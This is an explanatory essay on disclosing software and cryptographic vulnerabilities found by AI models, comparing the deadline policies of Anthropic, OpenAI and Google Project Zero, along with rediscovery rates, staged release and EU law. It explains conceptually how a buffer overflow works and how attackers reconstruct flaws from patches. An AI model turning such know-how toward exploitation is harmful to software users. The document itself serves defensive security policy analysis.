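# Disclosing vulnerabilities found by AI: deadlines, staged release and independent verification

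## What is vulnerability disclosure, and what changes when an AI finds the flaw?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or in a cryptographic design that lets someone break a security guarantee, for instance by reading private data or running their own code on another person's computer. Vulnerability disclosure means telling the people who can fix the flaw, the people who rely on the product, and eventually the public. Finders and software makers have argued for decades about who should be told, in what order and how soon.

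Those arguments assumed that finding a flaw was slow, skilled human work. Hendrix and Faler write in *Bugmageddon?* (2026) that since the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AI systems have found flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. The number of vulnerabilities made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025.

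### The life of one bug

In an invented example, a small open-source library opens image files for thousands of other programs. Each file starts with a header that gives the picture's width and height, and the library sets aside a block of memory for a picture of that size. It then copies in pixel data until the file ends, without checking whether the data fits. If the header declares a small picture but the file contains a large one, the library writes past the end of the block and over whatever the program keeps next to it. Programmers call this a buffer overflow.

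The bug ships and goes unnoticed for six years, until a researcher finds it. She shows that the flaw is real with a proof of concept, a small file that crashes the library every time. An exploit is a working attack, in this case a picture that overwrites memory so precisely that the program carries out the attacker's instructions instead of crashing. Project Zero (2019), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, says that almost none of its own proofs of concept would serve as an attack without substantial further work, partly because each usually covers only one of the flaws that an attacker must chain together.

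She writes privately to the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the library. Open-source maintainers are often unpaid volunteers; a company in this role is called a vendor. The maintainer has to triage the report, which means reproducing the crash, deciding whether it is a security problem or just a bug, and judging how severe it is. Severity is usually scored from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In the US government's National Vulnerability Database, scores up to 3.9 are rated low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical. A flaw that can be exploited just by getting a victim to open a picture might score 8.8.

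People discussing the flaw also need a common name for it. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorised organisations, many of them the software's own suppliers, assign each vulnerability an identifier and publish a CVE record describing it. The identifier can exist before the description does, in a state that the CVE Program (2020) defined as "reserved".

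While the maintainer works on a fix, Linux distributors and phone makers that ship their own copies of the library may also need to know about the flaw. They want the fix ready on the same day, so they may join an embargo, an agreement to keep the flaw secret until a set date. *Beyond automation*, by the Linux vendor Red Hat, describes two cases from 2026 in which this process failed. Details of a flaw named Dirty Frag leaked before anyone could develop a patch. The finders of another, Copy Fail, told the Linux kernel developers but not the vendors who ship systems built on the kernel.

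The two-line repair to the image library compares the sizes and stops if the data will not fit. The maintainer releases the patch with a public advisory that lists the affected versions, the damage an attacker could do and what users should do. Users then have to install the patch, and many don't. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001), then head of Microsoft's security response centre, looked back on a year of destructive computer worms. Vendors had patched the flaws long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, but few people had applied the patches.

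The security writer Bruce Schneier (2001) graphs the danger from a flaw over time. Danger rises when someone discovers the flaw, rises again as word spreads, and jumps when somebody writes a tool that lets unskilled people use it. The patch reduces the danger, though never to zero. He calls the area under the curve the window of exposure. People who want flaws kept secret and people who want them published both say they are trying to shrink it.

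### Keep quiet, publish, or coordinate

Silence has a better case than it may seem. Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper from 2004, imagines a well-meaning researcher who is the first person anywhere to find a flaw. If she discloses it, attackers learn of it too, and they break into the machines whose owners are slow to patch. Call the damage the public cost. If she says nothing and no attacker ever finds the flaw, the damage is nil. If an attacker does find it, there is first a period of quiet exploitation by a few people, the private cost, and then the public cost as well once the flaw comes to light. With *p* as the probability of rediscovery, disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

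*p* × (private cost + public cost) > public cost.

Suppose attackers do a quarter as much damage while a flaw is secret as they do once it is public. Then *p*, the chance that someone else finds the flaw, has to exceed 80 percent before disclosure is worthwhile. Even this threshold rests on an assumption that favours disclosure, since Rescorla treats everyone who rediscovers a flaw as an attacker. He also argues that *p* is probably small. If a program has a great many flaws and researchers find them more or less at random, two people are unlikely to find the same one, and his data on discovery rates did not let him rule out a practically endless supply. Ranum reached a similar view in *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game* (2007). After ten years of public disclosure, the rate of new vulnerabilities looked constant to him, and disclosure had mainly produced publicity for the finders.

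The randomness is the weak joint. When Rescorla (2004) defended the argument on a mailing list, another member, Thor Lancelot Simon, objected that long experience had taught him the opposite: the bugs he found were the ones other people were likely to find. Rescorla granted that the question was open and needed more study. Secrecy is also hard to grade by its results, since, as CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* points out, flaws that nobody discloses are by definition hidden from view. (CERT/CC is a long-standing coordination centre for vulnerability reports.)

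Rescorla left aside the question of whether publicity makes vendors behave better, for lack of good data. The case for publishing at once rests almost entirely on the claim that it does. In his 2007 essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier says that early finders reported flaws quietly to vendors or to CERT, which started in 1988 and published nothing until a fix existed. Vendors therefore had no reason to hurry, and many flaws stayed open for years. He argues that a flaw hurts the customer far more than the company, so the company treats it as a public relations problem, and only publication makes that problem big enough to make the company fix the flaw. Vague announcements did not work either, because vendors dismissed the flaws as theoretical. Full details also let outsiders confirm the flaw and test whether the patch closes it.

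Culp replied that publishing flaws had helped people write the worms, which used the published techniques and sometimes the same file names and identical code. He also argued that administrators do not need to know how a flaw works to install its patch. Schneier agreed that distributing ready-made attack tools was irresponsible and possibly criminal. They mainly disagreed about whether vendors would fix flaws without pressure, and the record up to 2001 favours Schneier.

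Coordinated disclosure tries to keep pressure on vendors while avoiding the damage that immediate publication can do. The finder tells the maintainer first, and the public after a fix or a deadline, so that users can have a patch by the time attackers have a description. Schneier's 2007 essay accepts this as a good idea only if the threat to publish stays real, which it often didn't when there was no deadline. Claburn (2010), in *Google Seeks Redefinition Of 'Responsible Disclosure'*, reports that Google's security team complained that vendors were invoking "responsible disclosure" to delay fixes indefinitely, sometimes for years, while attackers rediscovered the same flaws. Tavis Ormandy, a member of the team, had told Microsoft in June 2009 about a flaw that had been in Windows for 17 years. It was still unfixed when he published it the following January.

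The deadline became the compromise. It gives the vendor time to fix the flaw before it is made public, and the finder decides how much. CERT was already allowing 45 days in 2001, Google's team proposed at most 60 for critical bugs in 2010, and Project Zero later settled on 90, a figure that AI developers have since begun to revise. Project Zero says that its researchers had tried open-ended coordination for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Under the deadline, only 95 of its 2,131 reported flaws had become public without a patch by July 2025. This is strong evidence that deadlines get vendors to fix flaws, though Google's influence may also have played a part. Project Zero understands that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline.

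### Bugs that a patch repairs, and designs that it cannot

The image bug is an implementation bug, meaning that the design was sound but the code carried it out incorrectly. Installing the corrected code fixes the problem. Cryptographic software has implementation bugs too. For example, a program that checks digital signatures might skip a step and accept forgeries, and a patch would restore the step.

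Correcting the code can't fix a weakness in a cryptographic design. A cryptographic scheme is a recipe, usually a published standard, whose security depends on a mathematical task that nobody knows how to do fast enough. If someone finds a shortcut, every faithful implementation of the recipe is weak. Users then have to switch to another scheme, and both ends of a connection have to switch together because they must use the same one. Devices with the old scheme built into their chips may never switch, and encrypted messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded may stay readable whatever anyone does later. Switching can take years. Cryptographers announced a shortcut for SHA-1, a hash function that computes short fingerprints of files, in 2005, and the major browsers were still phasing out certificates that relied on it in 2017.

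A deadline works badly here because ninety days, though ample for changing two lines of code, is far too short for replacing a standard. Project Zero can tolerate publishing an unfixed bug because a patch usually arrives soon afterwards, but a replacement standard would not. Although Schneier strongly favoured publication, he opposed publishing flaws in critical systems when nobody could easily fix them and exploiting them would cause serious harm.

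Withholding the details of a flaw also has a drawback, because outsiders can't check the claim. In 2001 the researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in HDCP, Intel's system for encrypting digital video, but withheld it for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical and maintained that the system was secure. Schneier observed that a prospective buyer could only decide whether to trust Ferguson or Intel. Readers were in a similar position in early December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI reported weaknesses in cryptography now in use without naming any algorithm.

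### Two meanings of "staged release"

People use "staged release" for gradually releasing either the details of a flaw or the AI model that found it. Confusing the two matters because they can be released on different schedules.

Staged technical release means publishing a finding in steps, from the fact that it exists to the full method. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. These timelines cover flaws reported from January 2027. During the 30 days, anyone can get the patch, and the company withholds only the full technical explanation.

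Restricted model release means giving only selected users access to a model, at first or permanently, because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Anthropic gave Mythos to partner organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, and at first required them to keep their findings inside it. In May 2026, Quartz (2026) reported, the company changed the rules so that partners could share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers and the general public, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure standards. Regulators had been pressing for this in private, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. The change governed what partners could tell others about their findings, while who could use the model was a separate decision. A model can also be on general sale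 while a particular flaw is under embargo until its patch is ready. Knowing that access to a model is restricted therefore doesn't help a reader determine whether the maintainer knows of a bug.

### What AI changes

The most visible change is the number of findings. A model can produce candidate findings, possible vulnerabilities that nobody has checked yet, far faster than a maintainer can assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes handling such reports for curl, a data-transfer tool he maintains that has many billions of installations. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and the better-written ones take longer. Once he has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick. Disclosure customs are based on a maintainer handling one report before a deadline, but a maintainer with a queue may spend most of that time finding out which reports are real.

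AI also raises *p*, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw. Rescorla's case for silence depended on researchers searching the code at random. People who run the same few models over the same code don't search at random, and Stenberg already gets duplicate reports for this reason. As *p* approaches one, Rescorla's inequality holds whenever quiet exploitation does any damage at all, so silence is no longer worthwhile. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), a former head of security for the Go programming language, argues that confidentiality and embargoes now matter much less because attackers can use models to find the flaws themselves. He allows that not everyone has the best models yet, though he expected open models to catch up within one to three months. He also suspects that attackers have the same trouble sorting real flaws from false ones. Duplicate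 reports show only that well-meaning finders overlap, because attackers don't report what they find.

Attackers can also quickly turn a fix into an attack. Anyone who compares the image library before and after the patch will see a new size check and know where the flaw is. For this reason, Project Zero treats a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to disclosure. It says that attackers study patches and quickly work out the full details, even when the vendor and finder try to withhold them. This work used to take skill and patience, and a model that does it faster leaves users less time to install the update. It also weakens the old reassurance that turning a published bug report into a reliable attack takes more effort than most opportunists will make.

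These pressures affect disclosure deadlines differently. Maintainers flooded with reports need more time before publication, but there is less time available when other people are about to find the same flaw. Withholding an explanation also gives little protection if a model can reconstruct it from the patch. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left timelines open-ended by default because the company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, that would take longer to resolve. Anthropic expects the same increase but has chosen shorter deadlines.

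## How long do AI developers wait before publishing?

In late 2026, disclosure policies ranged from a 30-day wait to no fixed limit. Anthropic has promised to publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, starting with the reports it sends in January 2027. Google's Project Zero waits 90 days and has scheduled cuts to 60 and then 30. OpenAI sets no deadline. All three cite AI's growing abilities as a reason for their policies.

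### Where 90 days came from

Project Zero works with an AI developer, Google DeepMind, on a bug-finding project called Big Sleep, though it does not sell a model itself. Big Sleep took part in Project Zero's 2025 trial of early public notices (Willis, 2025). Project Zero's 90-day deadline is much older. Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 154 of the team's bugs by February 2015, 85 percent of them within the deadline. Of the 73 bugs both filed and fixed since October 2014, 95 percent were fixed within the deadline. The 95 percent figure makes vendors look better than they were, because it leaves out any bug from those months that was still open.

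The same month, the team began allowing vendors 14 more days if a fix was nearly ready. Of the 1,927 issues Project Zero has counted under that arrangement, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 in the extra 14 days.

In 2020 Project Zero tried publishing on day 90 even if a patch had come out weeks earlier. It expected that vendors who wanted their users to have time to install a patch would ship it sooner (Willis, 2021). Vendors did not noticeably speed up, and they still worried that details would appear before most users had updated. From 2021, the team's *90+30 policy* therefore gave vendors 90 days to produce a patch and, if they met that deadline, gave users another 30 days to install it before the details came out. A patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 meant publication on day 113. If a vendor missed the deadline, the extra 30 days did not apply.

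Willis hoped to shorten both periods soon, perhaps to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but the rule lasted until 13 November 2026, when Silvanovich (2026) announced a return to the 2020 approach in *Policy and Disclosure*. The team now publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not a patch exists. The wait drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

The new rule also removes the 14-day grace period. If vendors had kept to their old pace, that change alone would have meant those 238 late fixes came out after publication. Silvanovich explains that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over each one. Even deciding whether a bug counted as fixed could take several rounds of messages. Under the new rule, the publication date is the same whether or not the bug counts as fixed, so both sides can automate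 the process.

### The terms side by side

OpenAI, by contrast, sets no fixed deadline. Under the 22 September 2025 version of its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it usually waits for the vendor or maintainer to agree before publishing. It may publish without agreement if there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw, if nobody answers, if the recipient is unlikely to act or has been slow, if the law requires it, or if publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public interest. A maintainer who ignores a report therefore still risks publication but has no date to plan around, and outsiders have no deadline by which to judge whether OpenAI is late.

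| Policy | Wait after the report | If attackers are already using the flaw | Extra time | Full details after a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2025 version | No fixed wait | May publish, no date set | Not applicable | No fixed interval |
| Anthropic, reports before 1 January 2027 | 90 days | 7 days | 14 days | 45 days later |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days later |
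| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days later |
| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 | 7 days, under a wider Google policy | None | At the deadline, whenever the patch came |

Anthropic gives the most severe flaws the shortest deadline, while Project Zero uses the same deadline regardless of severity. Silvanovich, of Project Zero, argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. She is right about the likelihood, but expected harm depends on both, so a finder can still reasonably want the worst flaws fixed first. Her position is easier to defend because her team only reports flaws of substantial severity.

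### Anthropic's new terms on a calendar

Suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity bug on 10 January 2027. The deadline is 9 February, instead of 10 April under the old terms. If the maintainer is working on a fix and asks for more time, Anthropic may extend the deadline by 14 days, to 23 February. If nobody has replied by 25 January, the company aims to bring in an outside coordinator, but this does not pause the deadline.

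If the maintainer releases a patch on 30 January, Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days, until 1 March, before it publishes full technical details. If someone is already using the bug to attack users, the deadline is instead 17 January, and Anthropic may allow one more week.

A medium-severity bug from the same day would be due on 24 February. If Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who rates a bug medium instead of high gains 15 days. Anthropic can override the rating in some cases, such as when it has credible evidence of attacks.

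In its 16 November announcement, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic says it will agree a separate timeline with the vendor when software is hard to deploy, as in critical infrastructure, or when the repair means changing a technical specification. Many weaknesses in cryptographic designs would presumably qualify. The new deadlines also do not cover findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, pointed out that Anthropic did not say which deadline those findings follow.

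The policy also contains an ambiguity that predates the November changes. Garrity complained about it in June 2026 on behalf of the security company VulnCheck, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. Anthropic wrote in one sentence that it aimed to share details after 90 days or once a patch was out, whichever came first, and in another that it would wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Both sentences are still in the policy, with shorter periods. In the example above, the first gives a date of 30 January and the second gives 1 March. The two are compatible if Anthropic means to publish a short notice on the first date and the complete analysis on the second, as the word "full" suggests. But the policy doesn't define "details" or "full technical details", and it doesn't specify how much Anthropic will publish on 9 February if there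 is still no patch.

Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about whether to wait after a patch before publishing details. Silvanovich thinks waiting no longer gives users extra time to install the patch, now that models can work out the vulnerability from the patch itself, and that it can give people a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic has shortened the wait but kept it.

### The argument from rediscovery

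Anthropic's main reason for the change is that other people are increasingly likely to find the same bugs. It argues that a 90-day wait made sense when a flaw was likely to stay private for months.

How much this matters depends on the rate. Suppose other people find a given bug at a constant average rate per day. The chance that at least one of them finds it within a certain number of days is

1 − exp(−rate × days).

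Two invented rates of rediscovery illustrate the effect of a shorter wait. At 0.001 a day, the chance of rediscovery is 9 percent over 90 days and 3 percent over 30. At 0.01 a day, it is 59 percent over 90 days and 26 percent over 30. Shortening the wait from 90 days to 30 therefore reduces the risk by six percentage points at the lower rate and 33 at the higher rate.

But publishing before a patch is ready can also harm users. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each day that someone else finds the bug, and the vendor needs 60 days to write a patch whatever the deadline. With a 90-day deadline, there is a 45 percent chance that someone else finds the bug before the patch arrives, and that person may be harmless. With a 30-day deadline, everyone learns of the bug on day 30, and users spend the next 30 days without a patch. A shorter deadline helps users only if they can protect themselves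 another way, such as by switching off the vulnerable feature, or if it makes the vendor write the patch faster.

Silvanovich accepts part of this. She thinks delay still has some short-term benefit but that the benefit is shrinking, so the team is cutting its deadline in steps.

So far vendors don't seem to have become much faster at fixing bugs. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey and measurement study of AI in vulnerability research, analysed 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes bug reports to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix each one. The median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. In the latest quarter it was 148 days, based on only 28 fixed cases. Chrome's developers were quicker, taking a median of 36 to 45 days to fix bugs reported by outsiders in 2026.

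If nothing changed, more than half of both groups would miss a 30-day deadline. The first figure has long stayed just under the programme's limit, which may mean that vendors take the time they are given. That would be a reason to give them less. More encouragingly, Lbath and colleagues found that Chrome's median was 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder. They don't establish why, but the reports might have been better or the bugs easier.

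### What the rediscovery rate might be

Estimates of rediscovery rates from before the current models varied a great deal. Herr and Ablon (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, cited the RAND Corporation's figures for zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the vendor. Outsiders rediscovered 5.7 percent of a private collection each year, and the average flaw and its exploit lasted 6.9 years. At a constant rate, that is about 1.4 percent over 90 days and 0.5 percent over 30 days. If that rate still held, the risk of rediscovery would be a weak reason for short deadlines.

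*Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), by Herr, Schneier and Morris, begins with Heartbleed, a flaw that sat in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL for three years before a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon discovered it within a few days of each other. Their summary in Lawfare, *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, gives a rediscovery rate for Chrome bugs of 12.87 percent within 60 days. If the chance of rediscovery is the same each day, that is equivalent to about 19 percent over 90 days and 7 percent over 30. The rate across all the software they studied generally rose over eight years and reached 19.6 percent in 2016.

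The daily rates behind the RAND and Chrome figures differ by a factor of about 14. The two teams studied different kinds of bugs, and Herr and Ablon warned that the choice of time interval can change the result significantly.

Maintainers now report more overlap than either estimate would suggest. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, wrote on a security mailing list in April 2026 that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while these were still under embargo. He was supporting another member's view that people should treat any flaw found by a model as already public. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once, while the invalid reports had so far all been different. Large developers encounter the same overlap. According to OpenAI's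 *Patch the Planet*, the security company Wiz independently found both of the PHP flaws whose repair OpenAI helped coordinate in autumn 2026.

Researchers have also tested rediscovery directly. In *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), the security company AISLE took 95 publicly catalogued flaws that its own AI had found in eight projects, and gave the vulnerable code to ten cheap models. A model succeeded only if it identified the same piece of code, cause, attack condition and impact. The best model found 65 of the flaws in four passes, and the ten models together found 85. Cheap models can therefore repeat many of these discoveries. However, the researchers gave each model the one to seven files to examine for each flaw, while someone searching a whole codebase has to find the right place first. The models also did worse on code in C, the language of much basic internet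 software, than on web applications.

A smaller test had weaker results. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) took six bugs associated with Anthropic's Mythos model and gave three other models three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 found three of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none, but six bugs are too few to estimate a rediscovery rate.

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, help to explain why models might find the same bugs. They collected 2,457 bugs, not specifically security flaws, that maintainers of 20 projects had fixed over 18 months, and asked AI agents to look for bugs in the older code. The agents found at most 21 percent of those bugs. Most of their other findings were also real bugs, but ones the maintainers had not fixed. The different agents reported similar types of bug. Within a given type, repeated runs of one model overlapped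 with one another a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes. This is evidence against Rescorla's assumption that the search for bugs is random. A bug that maintainers have missed for years may be easy for the next person using a model to find.

Nobody has published a daily rate of rediscovery, which a deadline ought to depend on. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no figure. Converting Bagnall's figure of one third to a daily rate requires a guess about how quickly the repeats came. If all the repeats at Samba came within 90 days, which he doesn't say, the rate would be about 0.0045 a day, and shortening the wait from 90 days to 30 would cut the chance of rediscovery from 33 percent to 13. That would be a real gain if a maintainer could fix the bug in time. But this estimate is for one well-known project, and a library that few people scan might have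 a rate closer to RAND's.

These figures also leave out the time before the report. The disclosure window opens when the finder writes to the maintainer, but someone else can find the bug as soon as it exists. In June, Garrity calculated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog of candidate findings at its pace up to then. For a real bug near the back of that queue, cutting the deadline by 60 days would shorten the total wait only slightly.

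### The deadlines that passed

Anthropic's 90-day deadline did not always lead to publication. In May 2026 the company opened a public ledger of the flaws it had reported. When Garrity examined it nearly three weeks later, ten findings had passed 90 days without being disclosed, and another 168 would reach 90 days within a month. The number of fixed flaws on the ledger had stayed at 27 since the launch. Garrity called the ledger a meaningful first step and said the following month would be the real test.

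Five months later, in November, Anthropic said that it had still not published some high- and critical-severity reports that were more than 90 days old. It did not say how many there were, or whether any dated from Garrity's count. It gave the maintainers 30 more days, after which it would put the reports on its dashboard. Zorz noted that these flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long. The extension runs to about mid-December, so in early December nobody could yet tell whether Anthropic would keep to it.

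Anthropic may well have had good reasons for waiting. It said only that it would "aim" to publish on time, and publishing a serious flaw with no patch can hurt the people who use the software. But a deadline speeds up a vendor only if the vendor expects it to be enforced. Google concluded in 2015 that deadlines were improving patch times, "especially when enforced consistently", and Project Zero did publish unpatched flaws. If Anthropic keeps granting extra months to maintainers who miss the date, its 30-day deadline could put less pressure on them than Project Zero's 90-day deadline.

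### Can volunteers keep up?

Short deadlines are hardest on unpaid maintainers. Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects that already limited embargoes to 90 days. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (April 2026), he described their processes as "bursting at the seams" under the number of reports. A 30-day limit gives such a team a third of the time for each serious bug without reducing the number of reports.

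The vendors that receive most of Project Zero's reports raised other problems when Silvanovich and her colleagues consulted them. A very short deadline can lead a vendor to fix one bug before a worse one that has no deadline. If the deadline is clearly impossible, the vendor may stop trying to meet it. Because of these concerns, Project Zero decided to take more than a year to move to 30 days. Anthropic, which sends many of its reports to open-source projects, is making the same cut for serious bugs in one step, about six weeks after announcing it.

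Anthropic acknowledges that its deadlines may add to the pressure. In return, it offers guidance with each report, provides a patch where possible, and promises to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project a large batch. It also lists free help, including OSS Scanner for critical projects and six months of its Claude Ultra subscription for eligible maintainers. This should make individual reports quicker to handle. But someone who understands the code still has to check model-written patches, and Lbath and colleagues found that few published accounts include the number that prove correct. The agreement on pace also covers only Anthropic's reports, while a popular project receives reports from many finders at once.

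Maintainers themselves offer a better reply, which is that keeping a bug secret takes work. The team has to handle it through private channels, with fewer people, and prepare an announcement for a set day. Lang quotes one participant in the April discussion who was tempted to give up on embargoes for flaws found with language models, partly because there were so many reports and partly because the secret might get out anyway. For a maintainer in that position, a short embargo or none at all could be a relief.

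Bagnall argued that if a model can quickly turn a patch into an attack, it becomes more important for everyone who ships the software to release the fix on the same day, which takes coordination even when the flaw is hardly a secret. He also doubted that one process suits every project. Some of his colleagues seem to work full time on planning upgrades of OpenStack, a system for running data centres, while their workstations update curl automatically. Thirty days may be generous for a program like curl but far too short for one like OpenStack.

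On the evidence so far, a short deadline is easiest to justify for software that many people are scanning and that updates automatically, and hardest to justify for an obscure library with a single maintainer. Other people may take a long time to find the same bug in such a library, and fixing it may take even longer. Anthropic's extensions and exceptions let it treat the two cases differently. Project Zero has deliberately given up most of that flexibility so that it can apply its rule without arguing.

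### The legal duty falls on manufacturers

All of these deadlines are voluntary, and OpenAI states that its policy creates no contract. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets legal deadlines, but they apply to the makers of products with digital components. Under Article 14, which applies from 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning to the responsible national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

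The Act doesn't require an AI company to report a flaw it finds in someone else's product, and it sets no date for telling the public. A private report from Anthropic about a bug that nobody is exploiting doesn't start the manufacturer's reporting deadline. Volunteers who publish code outside any commercial activity don't count as manufacturers under the Act, but a company that sells a product containing their library does. If attackers start exploiting a flaw in that library to break into the product, the company must warn the authorities within a day of finding out, well before Anthropic's seven-day window ends.

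## How are technical details released in stages?

A deadline sets the day by which the public learns about a flaw. The details usually come out in stages, some before that day and some after. Nearly every detail helps attackers as well as defenders. The table shows a typical order, though finders often skip a step or take several at once.

| Step | Who learns what | What a defender can do | What an attacker can infer |
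|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | The maintainer gets everything the finder has | Reproduce the flaw and start on a fix | Nothing, unless the report leaks |
| Notice that a report exists | The public gets the product's name or a release date | Keep staff free, and ask the maintainer about a fix | Which product to search |
| Outside protections | Selected network and hosting firms get enough detail to block attacks | Shield customers who have not patched | Clues from any new filter they can observe |
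| Patch | Everyone gets the changed code | Install it | Where the flaw was |
| Short advisory | Everyone gets the affected versions, severity and workarounds | Choose which machines to update first | Which versions and settings to look for |
| Full write-up | Everyone gets the cause and an explanation | Check the patch and look for similar flaws | How the flaw works, without studying the patch |
| Working demonstration | Everyone gets something that triggers the flaw | Test whether their own machines are still vulnerable | A starting point for an attack |

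The private report is the only stage that helps defenders without also helping attackers. The PHP Foundation, which pays developers to work on the programming language PHP, calls it "a head start" in *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), because maintainers can check the problem and decide what to do next. At this stage, a finder can also publish a hash commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the secret report that later proves what the finder knew.

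Outside protections block an attack before it reaches the flawed program. For the invented image library, a web hosting company could reject pictures that contain more data than they declare, which would protect even customers who never install the patch. But someone who read the filtering rule could identify the flaw almost as easily as from the patch, so the company has to keep the rule secret until the patch is out.

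Working attack code is the detail that saves an attacker the most work, and some finders never publish it. In 2004 the researcher Stefan Esser found a critical flaw in PHP and kept his attack code private. Two commercial firms eventually wrote their own versions and kept those private too, according to *php2shell* (2026), an account by the security company Calif. The only other versions in circulation were fakes that attacked whoever ran them. Withholding the code worked fairly well when few people could recreate it.

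### Project Zero's early notices

Google Project Zero began giving early notice in July 2025, in a trial called Reporting Transparency. Willis announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would name the vendor or project, the affected product, the report date and the deadline. It would withhold technical details, proof-of-concept code and anything else it thought would materially help someone find the flaw. For example, one entry in the team's tracking table shows that Cisco received a report about its openh264 video software on 8 October 2026, with a deadline of 6 January 2027. Readers can't tell from the entry what kind of flaw it is or how serious it is.

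The notices are meant for companies that build other people's code into their own products. When a chip maker fixes a driver, a phone maker still has to add the fix to its own software before its phones are protected. Willis calls this delay the upstream patch gap. In a small example from the PHP project's *News Archive* (2026), the PHP team had to rebuild its Windows packages for four versions of PHP after an update fixed a flaw in Brotli, a compression library the packages can include. A company that sees an early notice can ask its supplier about the fix instead of waiting to hear.

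Willis expected objections from vendors with no other companies downstream, because they would get unwelcome attention for flaws that only they could fix. He accepted this drawback because such vendors had become a minority of those Project Zero reports to. He also denied that the notices would help attackers, since they contain no technical information.

Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors to patch quickly, but thought that a notice with no indication of severity could easily cause unnecessary panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when its researchers reduce confidence in competitors' products. One of his readers, Ian McKellar, replied that half the flaws then listed under the policy were in Google's own products. The team also seems to have kept applying the rule to its own employer, since the overdue reports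 in the table it updated on 3 November 2026 included five about Google's Android and Pixel products.

Willis's assurance about attackers is now less convincing. A single notice reveals very little, but the whole table shows where Project Zero was having success, which could help anyone deciding where to point a bug-finding model. Of the 44 open reports that were not yet overdue on 3 November, 30 concerned Apple's image-handling code. The hint is still vague. Cheap models did well in the HoF-Bench tests when researchers gave them the right few files, but "Image Codecs" covers far more code than that.

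It is hard to tell whether the notices have narrowed the upstream patch gap. The team wanted to record when each fix first reached a user's device, but it had dates for only 11 of the 57 resolved reports in the 2026 table. In all 11 cases, the fix reached a device on the day the vendor completed it, so there was no gap.

### The PHP flaws of 2026

The repair of two flaws in PHP in autumn 2026 went through most of the steps in the table. *PHP2Shell*, Wiz's account (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), reports that PHP powers about 70 percent of websites. A flaw in the language can expose a site whose own code is sound. Both flaws were errors in how PHP cleans up after a request fails, and either could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

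One of the vulnerabilities had been partly visible for years. Calif traces it to a public bug report from 2020 that seemed harmless at the time. The PHP Foundation, in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), says that a developer saw the first signs of danger in 2024 while fixing a different problem from an outside audit. Nobody could show a working attack, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree on a fix. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure".

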